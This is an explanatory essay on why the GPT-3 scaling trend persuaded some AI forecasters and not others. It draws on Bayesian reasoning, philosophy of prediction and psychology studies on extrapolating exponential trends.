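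*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. But researchers can want a slowdown without expecting AGI soon or thinking that scale will lead to it.

People who choose to forecast AI give much earlier dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group who signed up to predict the year's results. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, under the same definition for which the conference authors had given 2047. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Some of the earliest dates come from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless someone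 deliberately slows it down. The group includes Kokotajlo, who defended the GPT-3 paper in 2020.

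## Why might a steady trend be better evidence than an impressive demonstration?

The average machine-learning researcher's forecast changed only after the release of ChatGPT, which anyone could try. Irpan and Cotra had changed their forecasts earlier, mostly for reasons other than viral demonstrations. If a trend is better evidence than a demonstration, Irpan and Cotra judged well and the field was slow to change its forecast. There are decent reasons to think a trend is better evidence, but they depend on details that people often skip, such as how many failed attempts a demonstration leaves out.

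### How far should each one move a forecast?

Evidence favours a hypothesis when it is more likely to turn up if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds on the hypothesis are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio.

The numbers in this example are invented. Someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the gains from scale will continue for many years and an 80 percent chance that they will soon fade. Then a lab trains a much larger model. The chance that its loss falls on the trend is 90 percent if gains will continue and 20 percent if they will soon fade. The chance that it produces a striking demonstration is 95 percent if gains will continue and still 70 percent if they will soon fade, because a much larger model usually does something striking even when progress is slowing.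 The table counts 1,000 imagined futures, 200 in which gains continue and 800 in which they fade.

| News | Futures where gains continue | Futures where gains fade | Likelihood ratio | New probability that gains continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the trend | 180 | 160 | 4.5 | 53% |
| Loss off the trend | 20 | 640 | 0.125 | 3% |
| Striking demonstration | 190 | 560 | 1.36 | 25% |
| No striking demonstration | 10 | 240 | 0.17 | 4% |

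The person starts with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. An on-trend loss multiplies the odds by 4.5, which makes them 4.5 to 4 and raises the probability to 53 percent. The demonstration multiplies the starting odds by only 1.36, which raises the probability to 25 percent. The demonstration fits the optimistic view slightly better than the on-trend loss does (95 percent against 90), but it is much weaker evidence because it fits the pessimistic view almost as well.

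Different numbers reverse the result. The demonstration is the better evidence if the loss had more than a 66 percent chance of landing on the trend even when gains were about to fade. That could easily be true if the fading starts one model later, or if it affects useful abilities and not the loss. The demonstration is also the better evidence if it had less than about a 21 percent chance of appearing when gains were about to fade. It doesn't have to be likely even if gains continue. A demonstration with a 10 percent chance if gains continue and a 1 percent chance if they fade has a likelihood ratio of 10, and would raise the probability of continued gains from 20 percent to 71 percent.

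Trend evidence has no inherent advantage, so the argument for it has to be that most demonstrations have likelihood ratios close to 1 and most results on a well-measured curve don't.

Many demonstrations from the same model are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Five independent demonstrations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.36, would together count for about as much as the on-trend loss. But the tools and essays that people posted in July 2020 all came from GPT-3, and after the first few, more were almost certain to follow whichever view was right. The points on a scaling curve aren't fully independent either, because one team usually trains all the models with the same code and text.

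### The best of many tries

Selection pushes a demonstration's likelihood ratio towards 1. Suppose that 35 percent of GPT-3's joke tweets are usable and 7.5 percent of GPT-2's, the middle of Max Woolf's estimates, and that someone shows us one usable tweet without saying which model wrote it:

| Tries behind the tweet | Chance that GPT-3 produces a usable one | Chance that GPT-2 does | Likelihood ratio |
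|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 7.5% | 4.7 |
| 8 | 97% | 46% | 2.1 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 79% | 1.3 |
| 50 | almost 100% | 98% | 1.02 |

A usable tweet from a single try is decent evidence that the stronger model wrote it. The best of 50 tells us almost nothing.

In September 2020, the *Guardian* ran an opinion piece in which GPT-3 wrote that AI would not destroy humanity. According to Press Gazette's *Guardian opinion editor was blown away by AI written comment piece*, GPT-3 generated eight articles, to allow for its uneven quality, and an editor combined the most thought-provoking parts. People shared the piece more than 46,000 times. The Next Web (2020) complained that the newspaper had published neither the full originals nor its edits. The *Guardian* said it could have run one of the essays whole. That may well be true, but readers could not check it.

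Selection does much less harm when people report it. OpenAI published hand-picked GPT-2 samples but also reported that the model wrote something reasonable about half the time on topics common in its training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and could do badly on technical ones. In May 2019 the lab also released a dataset of outputs from all four sizes of GPT-2, with about 250,000 samples for each model and setting. Researchers can measure these outputs and compare them across model sizes, so the dataset is closer to trend evidence than to a demonstration.

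Researchers also make choices when they plot a scaling curve, such as leaving embeddings out of the parameter counts, and labs decide which curves to publish. But the scaling papers state most of their choices, and each choice applies to a whole series of models, so other researchers can test how much it matters. Pearce and Song did this for the embeddings.

### What the next model will do, and what it will cost

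People can agree about what a demonstration showed and still draw opposite conclusions from it. Dario Amodei describes this happening with GPT-2 in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), an interview with the investor Anjney Midha. OpenAI's researchers gave the model five English sentences with their French translations, then a sixth sentence in English. It produced a terrible French translation, perhaps worse than replacing each word from a dictionary. Other people saw a bot that translated badly, but Amodei's group saw the beginning of something amazing, because they knew of no limit to how far they could scale the model up.

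The translation couldn't settle this disagreement, which was about models that didn't exist yet. Scores from models of several sizes could at least have shown whether translation was improving and how fast.

A curve isn't conclusive either, because extending it assumes that whatever produced it will keep working at a larger scale. Branwen doubted this before GPT-3 because other labs' large models seemed disappointing, which was a reasonable basis for disagreeing with the trend. But the curve gave Branwen a default forecast to depart from for specific reasons, which a single demonstration doesn't provide.

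Compute is also something that money can buy, so a curve puts a price on further progress. *The Scaling Hypothesis* extends the GPT-3 team's line to a hypothetical GPT-4 with 1,000 times the compute:

L = 2.57 × (3.64 × 10<sup>6</sup>)<sup>−0.048</sup> ≈ 1.24

If GPT-3 cost roughly $5 million and computing got no cheaper, a model trained with 1,000 times the compute would cost $5 billion and have a loss 28 percent lower than GPT-3's, which was about 1.73. A company or a government can use that estimate to decide whether the model is worth the money. Branwen also pointed out that GPT-3 had used only about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program from DeepMind, so labs could clearly afford to use more.

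Even an impressive demonstration could not have produced budgets as large as those Amodei had in mind when Anthropic began. Midha recalls Amodei saying that the new company could get by with "like $500", which Midha took to mean $500,000. Amodei meant $500 million. In the 2023 interview, Amodei said the most expensive models cost about $100 million, and he expected this to reach around $1 billion the next year and perhaps $10 billion in 2025.

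The price is only for a lower loss, though, and not for any particular ability.

Cost can also make a trend look unsustainable. In 2018, OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Starting from GPT-3's $5 million, and ignoring cheaper hardware, that pace leads to a trillion-dollar training run by 2025. Some people concluded that the growth would have to stop by then, and that progress would stall unless human-level AI arrived first. Later estimates put the doubling time at six to ten months, a pace that could continue for much longer. But the argument was sensible given the 2018 figure, and the people who made it expected human-level AI to be far off because they took the trend seriously.

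### Does it matter that the prediction came first?

Kaplan and colleagues published their equations four months before the GPT-3 paper reported a loss close to their trend line. Philosophers would call this a prediction. If the team had instead fitted the equations to GPT-3's loss, the equations would only have accommodated it. Most people find a successful prediction more impressive than an accommodation, and philosophers have long argued about whether they are right.

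The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill in the 1840s. Whewell thought a theory that predicted a surprising result must be true, because it couldn't have done so by chance. Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later argued that it makes no difference whether the hypothesis or the data comes first. He thought hypotheses proposed before the data were stronger only because the people who proposed them usually had some other reason to believe them.

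A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher helps explain why the feeling is so common. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and guesses the next flip. Another person writes down all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. We would trust the second person about the last flip, because 99 correct guesses are very unlikely to be luck. But another philosopher, Marc Lange, changed the example so that the 99 flips alternate between tails and heads. Then it hardly matters whether someone wrote the sequence down in advance, because anyone can see the pattern.

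Scaling laws look more like the alternating flips. The pattern is a straight line through many models. Someone who first saw it in June 2020, with GPT-3 already on the chart, would have had nearly as much reason to extend it as someone who drew it that January.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, reach a compatible view by asking what can go wrong with accommodation, which is fitting a theory to known data. Measurements contain random errors, so a good theory shouldn't match them perfectly. A theorist who adjusts a curve until it passes through every point has overfitted it. The curve follows the errors as well as the pattern, so it will do worse on new data. They think accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

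They imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny Predictor proposed her theory after seeing part of the data and then predicted the rest accurately, while Annie Accommodator saw everything first. If we don't know what the theories are or how the scientists built them, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit. If we can compare the theories directly, knowing who predicted what adds nothing. The comparison uses a score from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

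score = log Pr(data | best-fitting curve) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable numbers in the equation. Adding another is worthwhile only if it raises the log probability of the data by more than 1. Kaplan's compute law has two adjustable numbers and covers a hundred-million-fold range of compute, so readers of the January paper could see that it was unlikely to be overfitted.

GPT-3 was a valuable test even though, on this account, the worry it settled was already small. Akaike's score estimates how well a curve will fit new data of the same kind, but GPT-3 was far larger than any model in the original study. The trend could have followed a line through all the earlier models and still bent just beyond the largest. GPT-3's result would have been about as valuable if the team had known it from the start and drawn one line through all the models.

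Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test captures this better than timing does. In her account, a hypothesis faces a severe test when it would probably fail if it were false. When a teacher calculates a class's average from the individual scores, the hypothesis about the average comes entirely from the data, but it still passes a severe test because a wrong average wouldn't match the scores. In the illustration above, the test would be more severe if the chance of an on-trend loss when gains are about to fade were lower than 20 percent.

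Mayo also explains when looking for patterns after collecting the data is dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. With so many pairs to check, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. Someone who plots dozens of test scores against model size and shows only the straightest lines makes the same mistake. The GPT-3 paper's average over 42 tests is less prone to this mistake because it includes tests on which size hardly helped.

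Timing matters more when we have to judge people and can't inspect their reasoning. If researchers say they expected GPT-3 but wrote nothing down, we can't tell whether they predicted it or fitted an explanation to the result afterward. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, discuss a scientist who pretends to have predicted results she already had. This seems dishonest, and they suggest the natural explanation is that she claims more support for her theory than she has. That explanation works only if predicting a result supports a theory more than explaining a known one.

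Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that predictions also have a weakness, because scientists who have already committed to a hypothesis may have a motive to manipulate new data to fit it. Data collected before the hypothesis was proposed don't raise this suspicion. OpenAI made the prediction, trained GPT-3 and measured the loss itself. There is no sign that it manipulated the data, but a result from a different lab would have been stronger evidence.

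### What a loss figure leaves out

A loss of 1.73 means very little to someone who hasn't seen what a model with that loss can write. *The Scaling Hypothesis* tells readers to look through GPT-3's samples, including the random ones OpenAI released, because the benchmark graphs give a poor idea of what using the model is like. For example, GPT-3 could write JavaScript tutorials that mostly worked. Branwen suggested that researchers design new benchmarks for this kind of flexible writing. Until they did, samples were the best evidence available, and with random samples, at least, nobody had picked out the good ones.

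We can also learn about future models from a demonstration if we know how little effort went into it. Amodei already believed in scaling, but GPT-3's Python programs surprised him. GPT-3 could write simple programs for new situations, including some it couldn't have copied from anywhere, when the conventional wisdom was that language models couldn't reason at all. Amodei explains to Midha that Python made up only 0.1 to 1 percent of the text OpenAI had scraped from the web, and that nobody had made a special effort to include it. He concluded that more programming text and more compute would improve this ability enormously. He couldn't have learned this from the loss curve, because it averages over every kind of text.

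Demonstrations are most useful as evidence against claims that something is impossible. If someone claims that no language model can write a working program for a new problem, one genuine example proves them wrong, however many failures came before it. Branwen quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the only secret about the atomic bomb worth keeping was that it was possible, because scientists approach a problem differently once they know it has an answer.

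### Should a model that lands on the trend change anyone's mind?

The forecaster Matthew Barnett was known for long timelines and in 2022 offered to bet against people with short ones. That December, weeks after ChatGPT's release, he said he had substantially changed his mind. He had tried GPT-3 earlier, but he had never been good at finding prompts, and its replies in conversation were often incoherent. ChatGPT persuaded him that a problem that had looked like a serious barrier was no harder than others that language models were already solving. He did not think ChatGPT had major new abilities, and he blamed his earlier view on not knowing what GPT-3 could already do.

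Barnett had also built a forecasting model that predicted human-level language models by 2030, and wrote that the model had perhaps deserved more trust. Barnett's new median date for transformative AI, defined as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30 percent in a year or has a comparable effect, was 2047. If there were no deliberate delays, unrelated catastrophes or basic errors in the reasoning, Barnett would have bet weakly on a date before 2039. Only part of the change came from using ChatGPT, because Barnett had also cut the expected delay from regulation from 20 years to between 3 and 10.

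The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that people should try to make such changes earlier. Carlsmith was writing about the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI, but the reasoning applies to timelines too. Someone who expects the next model to be much better should include that improvement in their forecast before seeing the model.

People can still sometimes predict which way their beliefs will probably move. Someone who is 99 percent sure who won an election can expect the newspaper to raise that to 100. The large chance of a small rise balances the small chance of a fall to zero, so the expected change is zero. In the illustration above, the person's probability rises to 53 percent in some futures and falls to 3 percent in others, but the average over all 1,000 futures is still 20 percent. It follows that nobody should think it more than 50 percent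 likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10 percent likely that it will rise tenfold.

Someone who has accepted a trend therefore has little left to learn from another point on it. Suppose that the person in the illustration sees four on-trend results in a row, each an independent test with the same likelihoods as before:

| Result | Probability before | Probability after | Rise in percentage points |
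|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 53% | 33 |
| Second | 53% | 84% | 31 |
| Third | 84% | 96% | 12 |
| Fourth | 96% | 99% | 3 |

The likelihood ratio is 4.5 for each result. But by the fourth, the person thinks there is an 87 percent chance that the loss will fall on the trend, so they are hardly surprised when it does.

To show how people go wrong, Carlsmith imagines someone in 2023 who is 80 percent sure that a future model called GPT-6 will be frighteningly capable. This person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent if GPT-6 is that capable and 10 percent if it isn't, which makes 18 percent overall. When GPT-6 proves as capable as expected, the person's estimate jumps to 50 percent. If 50 percent is the right response to such a model, the overall estimate in 2023 should have been 42 percent (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10).

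Carlsmith admitted to a similar mistake. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65 percent. Together these imply about 92 percent confidence that catastrophe would be avoided even if such systems existed. Carlsmith soon realised that anyone facing those systems would be much more worried, and more than doubled the 5 percent estimate. The language models of early 2023 also influenced Carlsmith's view, although Carlsmith had expected rapid improvement and had no theory predicting a departure from the trend. Carlsmith had believed in the improvement only abstractly until using the models made it feel real.

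By this standard, many people had good reason to change their forecasts after ChatGPT. Some had doubted that scaling would keep working, and it did. Others had accepted the loss curve but didn't know what a given loss meant in practice, so they also learned something, as Barnett did about GPT-3. The change is harder to defend for people who would have predicted a model about this good if asked. They had accepted the trend without working out what else they should believe if it continued.

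Carlsmith also warns against the opposite mistake of sticking close to an old estimate to look consistent. If the old estimate was made carelessly, it is better to admit this and move all the way to the right one. Barnett could have changed his view sooner by trusting the forecasting model, but changing it in December 2022 was still better than defending the earlier bets.

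## Why did the trend persuade some people and not others?

Anyone could download the 2020 papers, so good arguments for trusting the trend can't by themselves explain why Irpan changed a forecast and most language researchers didn't. The readers must have differed, perhaps in their existing beliefs, training, incentives or social circles. Nobody has tested any of these explanations on GPT-3 and the scaling laws, so the evidence comes from what people wrote at the time and from psychology experiments on other subjects, such as epidemics and sales figures.

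### What people already believed

Differences in prior beliefs are the explanation with the most direct evidence, because several people described what they believed beforehand. *The Scaling Hypothesis* estimates that in 2010, everyone who really believed in deep learning would have fit into a medium-sized conference room. Branwen names Moravec, Sutskever and Amodei among the few who expected the following decade's progress.

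Some of the people who were persuaded already had a theory that GPT-3 fitted. In 1998, Moravec had argued that AI researchers would not get time on supercomputers, which would go to more prestigious work such as physics simulations. AI would have to wait until enough computing power cost about $1,000. As Branwen points out, AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the deep learning boom, came from a graduate student using two $500 graphics cards. Someone impressed by that prediction would have seen GPT-3 as the next step, though anyone who remembered that Moravec's earlier dates had failed could reasonably have been less impressed.

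People who thought that language needs built-in structure could accept the curve. About half of the language researchers surveyed in 2022 still held that view for some problems. On this view, loss measures how well a program imitates text, and GPT-3 showed that a company can improve the imitation by spending more. GPT-3's loss was about as likely to fall on the trend whether or not scale leads to general intelligence, so the result gave them no reason to change their forecasts.

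Readers who agreed about the strength of the evidence could still reach very different conclusions if they had started with different beliefs. A likelihood ratio of 4.5, as in the earlier illustration, raises one reader's probability for the idea from 2 percent to 8 percent and another's from 60 percent to 87 percent, so the first reader still thinks it is probably wrong.

DeepMind's reported view shows how someone could believe in large models and still be unmoved by GPT-3. According to Branwen, an outsider to the lab, DeepMind thought that rats and people share most of intelligence, so an AI as capable as a rat would be most of the way to human level. On this view, language was a late addition to the basic brain, so a better text predictor was not an obvious milestone, however smoothly it improved with scale.

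Branwen also suggests that experts dismiss a system because they know how it works, and quotes Moravec on the chess matches between Garry Kasparov and IBM's Deep Blue. Kasparov thought he saw signs of a mind in the machine, while its builders saw only engineering. Moravec predicted that the engineers who knew a machine best would be the last to admit it had a mind. That explanation might fit some of the people who called GPT-3 just a bigger GPT-2, but not its builders, who knew its workings best and were among those most convinced by the trend.

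### Training and access

A background in physics may have made some people more willing to trust the trend. Several physicists co-wrote the scaling papers, including Kaplan, whose doctoral thesis was in theoretical physics, a field where power laws are common and sometimes hold over an enormous range. Brown recalled that the physicists on the GPT-3 team trusted the straight line more than he did. His recollection is the best evidence for this explanation, but it concerns a handful of people who may have joined the project because they already found the idea plausible.

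Experiments on reading graphs give this explanation mixed support. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) showed graphs of invented daily COVID-19 cases in three countries to 95 Lithuanian students, half studying foreign languages and half computer science. Some students saw ordinary axes and others saw a logarithmic vertical axis. When the students had to read off a value, 86 percent were right with ordinary axes and 42 percent with the logarithmic one. When they had to predict which of two countries a third would come to resemble, 60 percent were right with ordinary axes and 96 percent with the logarithmic one.

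The computer science students initially did no better than the language students, though they learned more from a short lesson given to both groups. But *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) found that people who knew more mathematics underestimated exponential growth less, in a larger experiment with 521 participants. So training probably helps somewhat. It seems more likely to explain differences between machine-learning researchers and the public than differences among the researchers, because most of them see logarithmic axes regularly.

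Access to results and computing power also affected who was persuaded. OpenAI's staff saw results before anyone else and could train another model if they doubted the trend. A university researcher with the same doubts could not afford to, since by Branwen's estimate training GPT-3 cost more than employing five machine-learning researchers for a year.

Google is a strong counterexample to this explanation. Its researchers had invented the Transformer, and it had the hardware and money to run the test, yet OpenAI ran it first. Access let people who already took the trend seriously check it, but does not seem to be why they took it seriously.

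### Extending a curve by eye

People tend to underestimate exponential growth. In 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, where each number is about 2.7 times the one before. Five steps later the series reaches 22,026. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90 percent of participants gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

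Timmers and Wagenaar explain in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that people made these errors because they multiplied at each step, but by too little. Most behaved as if the exponent were about a fifth of its real size when they saw numbers, and about a twenty-fifth when they saw a graph. If we ignore the other term in their model, that gives an answer of about 400 for numbers and about 180 for a graph.

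The wording of the question makes a big difference. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, a highly educated group estimated how far a disease would spread. Some people read the daily growth rate, and others read how long cases took to double:

| Description of the growth | Share of people biased | Median answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 65% | 5,000 | 12,923 |
| Doubling every 8 days | 41% | 15,000 | 13,105 |
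| 26% a day | 90% | 15,000 | 999,253 |
| Doubling every 3 days | 67% | 256,000 | 997,376 |

Many of these people knew about the bias and showed it anyway.

The compute that labs used grew exponentially, but a scaling law doesn't describe exponential growth, since each further drop in loss takes more compute than the last. If sceptics underestimated exponential growth, then, their mistake would have been about compute. Suppose that training compute doubles every six months. After five years it has grown about a thousandfold, and Kaplan's compute law implies a 29 percent lower loss. Someone who uses only a fifth of the true exponent for compute growth expects compute to grow fourfold and the loss to fall by 7 percent. This person could accept the scaling law completely and still expect little progress.

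Probably few researchers made this mistake. Timmers and Wagenaar gave students 30 seconds per problem and told them not to use formal mathematics, whereas a researcher can use a calculator. OpenAI had also published its estimate of compute growth as a doubling time, the form that produces smaller errors. The bias more plausibly explains the general public's reaction.

Following AI closely might make its progress look slower. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students three, five or seven points from the same stretch of an exponential curve and asked them to extrapolate it. Students who saw seven points gave answers about a third as large as those who saw three. Wagenaar and Timmers thought this was because people look at the differences between neighbouring points, which are smaller when the points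 are closer together. A researcher who reads about every new model might see a series of small improvements, while someone who checks every two years sees a large one. This is only a guess, because nobody has tested it on AI researchers.

OpenAI drew its charts on logarithmic axes, where the trend was a straight line. Ciccione and colleagues found that people extend straight lines precisely and with little bias. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked for the number of cases on day 30. For the slowest-growing of five viruses, the answers were about right on a logarithmic axis and far too low on ordinary axes. For the three fastest-growing, the logarithmic axis helped mainly in comparison with an ordinary axis that ran to ten times the height of the data. So sceptics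 could probably see where OpenAI's line led, but they doubted that it would stay straight.

Logarithmic axes can also make people overestimate growth. The students in the experiment by Melnik-Leroy and colleagues predicted too few cases when the graph had an ordinary axis, but too many when it had a logarithmic one.

### Expecting trends to fade

People who forecast from a graph tend to flatten the trend, placing their forecasts below a rising line and above a falling one. Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), in *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, gave 18 series to 350 business students and found that the students' forecasts responded to trends differently from a simple regression, which fits a straight line and extends it. This habit would lead people to expect a higher loss from the next model than a scaling law implies.

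In *Trend Damping*, Harvey and Reimers (2013) compared three explanations. People might adjust too little from the last point, drift towards the average of the other trends in the experiment, or have learned from life that trends usually fade. In the first of three experiments, 793 people saw graphs of a company's sales over 50 periods and forecast the next eight.

When a series was levelling off or rising only gently, people made the opposite error and forecast more growth than the trend implied. Staying too close to the last point can't explain this, because it would have made their forecasts too low. Both errors also appeared in the third experiment, where each person saw only one series and so had no other trends to adjust towards. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people have a sense of how fast things normally grow, and adjust steep trends down and shallow ones up to match it.

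A researcher who in 2020 expected scaling to level off was using a rule that usually works. Animal populations, tumours and the spread of new technologies typically grow quickly at first, then level off as they run out of room to grow. Harvey and Reimers cite two forecasting competitions, with 1,001 and 3,003 real time series, in which flattening the trend improved longer-range statistical forecasts.

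The same studies suggest flattening a trend more when the data are noisy or erratic. Kaplan's data fit a line unusually closely over a very wide range of compute, so there was less reason than usual to flatten it. Branwen's doubts before GPT-3 rested partly on scattered results from other labs' models. Those doubts look a lot like trend damping, which was a reasonable response to scattered data.

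We can't tell from the experiments whether people would forecast too much or too little change in loss. On ordinary axes, the loss curve is already levelling off, and people tend to forecast too much change for curves like that. On logarithmic axes, it is straight, and how steep it looks depends on how someone draws the chart. Trend damping, the tendency to forecast less change than a trend implies, fits what the doubters wrote, but the experiments aren't enough to predict it.

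### Do graphs persuade on their own?

Just as sceptics may have underestimated how steep the trend was, believers may have put too much faith in a chart because it looked scientific. Tal and Wansink (2014), in *Blinded with science*, reported that a graph could make a claim more convincing even when it added no information. They described a medication to people and showed some of them such a graph. According to Cornell's press release on Newswise, *Blinded by Non-Science*, 96.6 percent of those who saw the graph believed the medicine worked, compared with 67.7 percent of the others. The effect was stronger among people with more faith in science.

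The finding that adding a chart makes text about a drug more persuasive didn't hold up. Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, ran four replications with 623 people in all. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The chart seemed to help people understand how well the drug worked, but only very slightly.

The original result would have been a poor explanation anyway. Tal and Wansink's graph repeated information already in the text, whereas OpenAI's charts contained the measurements. And if charts persuaded people who trust science, AI researchers should have been easy to persuade, but most of them weren't.

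### Who stood to gain

*The Scaling Hypothesis* explains the scepticism less charitably. Branwen claims that AI researchers who talk about the future care mainly about "supporting the status quo, placating public concern, and remaining respectable", and would make the same public statements whether or not the hypothesis were true. Branwen also mocks researchers who called large models wasteful while promoting their own, cheaper approaches. As a precedent, the essay cites a 1940 *Scientific American* article about the atomic bomb, "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", published after Britain had begun its bomb project.

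There is little evidence that experts rejected scaling for social or professional reasons. Branwen cites their tone and how few of those who had predicted failure in the mid-2010s later admitted their mistake, but neither establishes a motive. The 2022 survey of language researchers counts against the idea that they were trying to fit in, because respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed in scaling and still mostly rejected it themselves. The survey doesn't rule out that some were protecting their own methods. Most respondents were academics, and professors who can't afford to train a model like GPT-3 lose influence if size is what matters.

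Critics of the labs say that self-interest also shapes the labs' views. A company that sells large models and needs investors benefits when people believe that larger models will keep improving, and its staff gain money and status. Branwen's own account of OpenAI offers some support for this charge. According to Branwen, OpenAI had no patron like Google and had to compete for very expensive engineers, so it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. It also had little to lose from betting on scale, because it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach. Branwen attributes the bet to conviction, but the same facts would also fit a company that needed something exciting to tell investors.

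Both charges should meet the same standard. If money explains who believed in scaling, Google should have been among the first believers, since it owned more computing power than almost anyone and would have gained enormously. But it was slower than OpenAI. Some of Anthropic's founders say they noticed the pattern before it had made anyone rich, but they wrote this when their company depended on scaling. Like Branwen's explanation of the sceptics, the financial explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is true.

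Branwen also challenges the sceptics to say whether they had predicted in writing what GPT-3 would be able to do. That is a fair test, but most believers fail it too, since Branwen knew of nobody who had made numerical predictions of those abilities.

Even a proven motive wouldn't settle who was right. If a professor would dismiss scaling whatever the facts were, the dismissal is no evidence either way about whether scaling works. The same is true of a lab's confidence if the lab would express it regardless, so we should look at the measurements instead.

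### Better informed, or easier to convince?

Many of the people persuaded early had ties to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky founded, or to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Cotra worked for a foundation closely linked to effective altruism. Kokotajlo defended the GPT-3 paper on LessWrong. Irpan was less involved, but one of Yudkowsky's essays had influenced the 2020 forecast.

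These communities did have some advantages. Their members had argued about computing power and AI timelines for years, and many of them wrote down probabilities. When the scaling laws appeared, a typical machine-learning researcher had no forecast to update, but Cotra was already building one with compute as the main variable and could readily use a better estimate of how compute affects performance.

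But people also join these communities because they already think powerful AI could arrive within their lifetimes. Such a group will tend to accept news of fast progress, whether or not the news is good evidence. Its members also weren't obviously better at foreseeing what kind of AI would succeed. Much of the safety research they discussed before 2020 concerned hypothetical AI designs that had little in common with language models.

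The trend did not persuade everyone on LessWrong. nostalgebraist's criticism of the GPT-3 paper appeared there, and Barnett, another writer on the site, remained unconvinced until ChatGPT came out. Other commenters in 2020 doubted that Google, with its talent and hardware, could have overlooked something so valuable.

The communities may also look more persuaded than they were, because their members publish their forecasts. A researcher who changed a forecast by ten years without publishing the change left no record. People also remember the early converts because the trend continued. If it had stopped at 200 billion parameters, people would now cite the converts' posts as examples of gullibility and remember nostalgebraist's post instead.

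Both explanations are probably partly true. To separate them, someone would need forecasts that community members and ordinary researchers made before 2020 on the same questions, including some about areas where progress then disappointed, such as self-driving cars. People who merely lean towards expecting fast progress would do well only where AI advanced quickly, while better-informed people would also do well where it didn't.

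## Does a falling loss show that AI is becoming more capable?

By 2021, many people with different views of where language models were heading agreed that the loss would keep falling as labs spent more, but not on what that meant. Few people want a program just for predicting the next token, so the scaling laws help forecast AI progress only if a lower loss brings abilities that people do want. Later evidence partly supports this. A lower loss is a good sign that a model is better overall, at least if the training text stays the same, but it is a poor guide to which abilities the model will gain and when.

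### The weak step in the enthusiasts' argument

One of the clearest statements of the enthusiasts' argument comes from someone who rejected it. nostalgebraist, who had called the GPT-3 paper disappointing, drafted *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021) in July 2021 and posted it unfinished that November. The post breaks the argument into four claims:

1. Labs can keep lowering the loss by adding compute and data, without new ideas.
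2. The loss could fall all the way to the floor set by the randomness of text, where no patterns are left to learn.
3. A model at that floor would have a large share of human abilities. To predict a debate among the world's leading economists, for example, it would have to come up with each one's arguments.
4. Models get smarter fast enough along the way for this to matter soon.

nostalgebraist accepted the first three claims but pointed out that they don't imply the fourth. A noticeably smarter model might need ten times more compute, or it might need 10<sup>100</sup> times more. Most of the abilities people care about might even lie in the last sliver of loss above the floor, too thin for anyone to measure. Enthusiasts answered that GPT-3 was already much smarter than GPT-2, after a single affordable increase in scale.

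nostalgebraist doubted that GPT-3's few-shot scores could establish this. A language model learns to continue a text as its writer would have, mistakes included, so a prompt may not bring out everything the model can do. To find out whether a mouse can solve a maze, a researcher puts food at the end. The equivalent for a language model is fine-tuning, which directly rewards the right answers. On most tasks in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 with a prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. Either the prompts were hiding much of GPT-3's ability or the extra size had added very little, and the scores couldn't show which.

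Few-shot scores also mix the ability to do a task with the ability to work out from the prompt which task to do, and larger models are better at both. The pseudonymous researcher janus looked into why GPT-3 translated French badly without examples. Often it had produced a blank line or repeated the French instead of attempting a translation, so the examples mostly showed it which task to do.

This is a good objection to the GPT-3 paper's charts, but a weaker one to the wider argument. People who use a model need it to understand what they are asking for, so getting better at guessing this is useful in itself. nostalgebraist also added a correction in November, citing a paper from that March in which automatically tuned prompts made GPT models about as good on SuperGLUE as BERT models of similar size. That suggests ordinary prompts had failed to bring out a lot of the models' ability, although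 nostalgebraist knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

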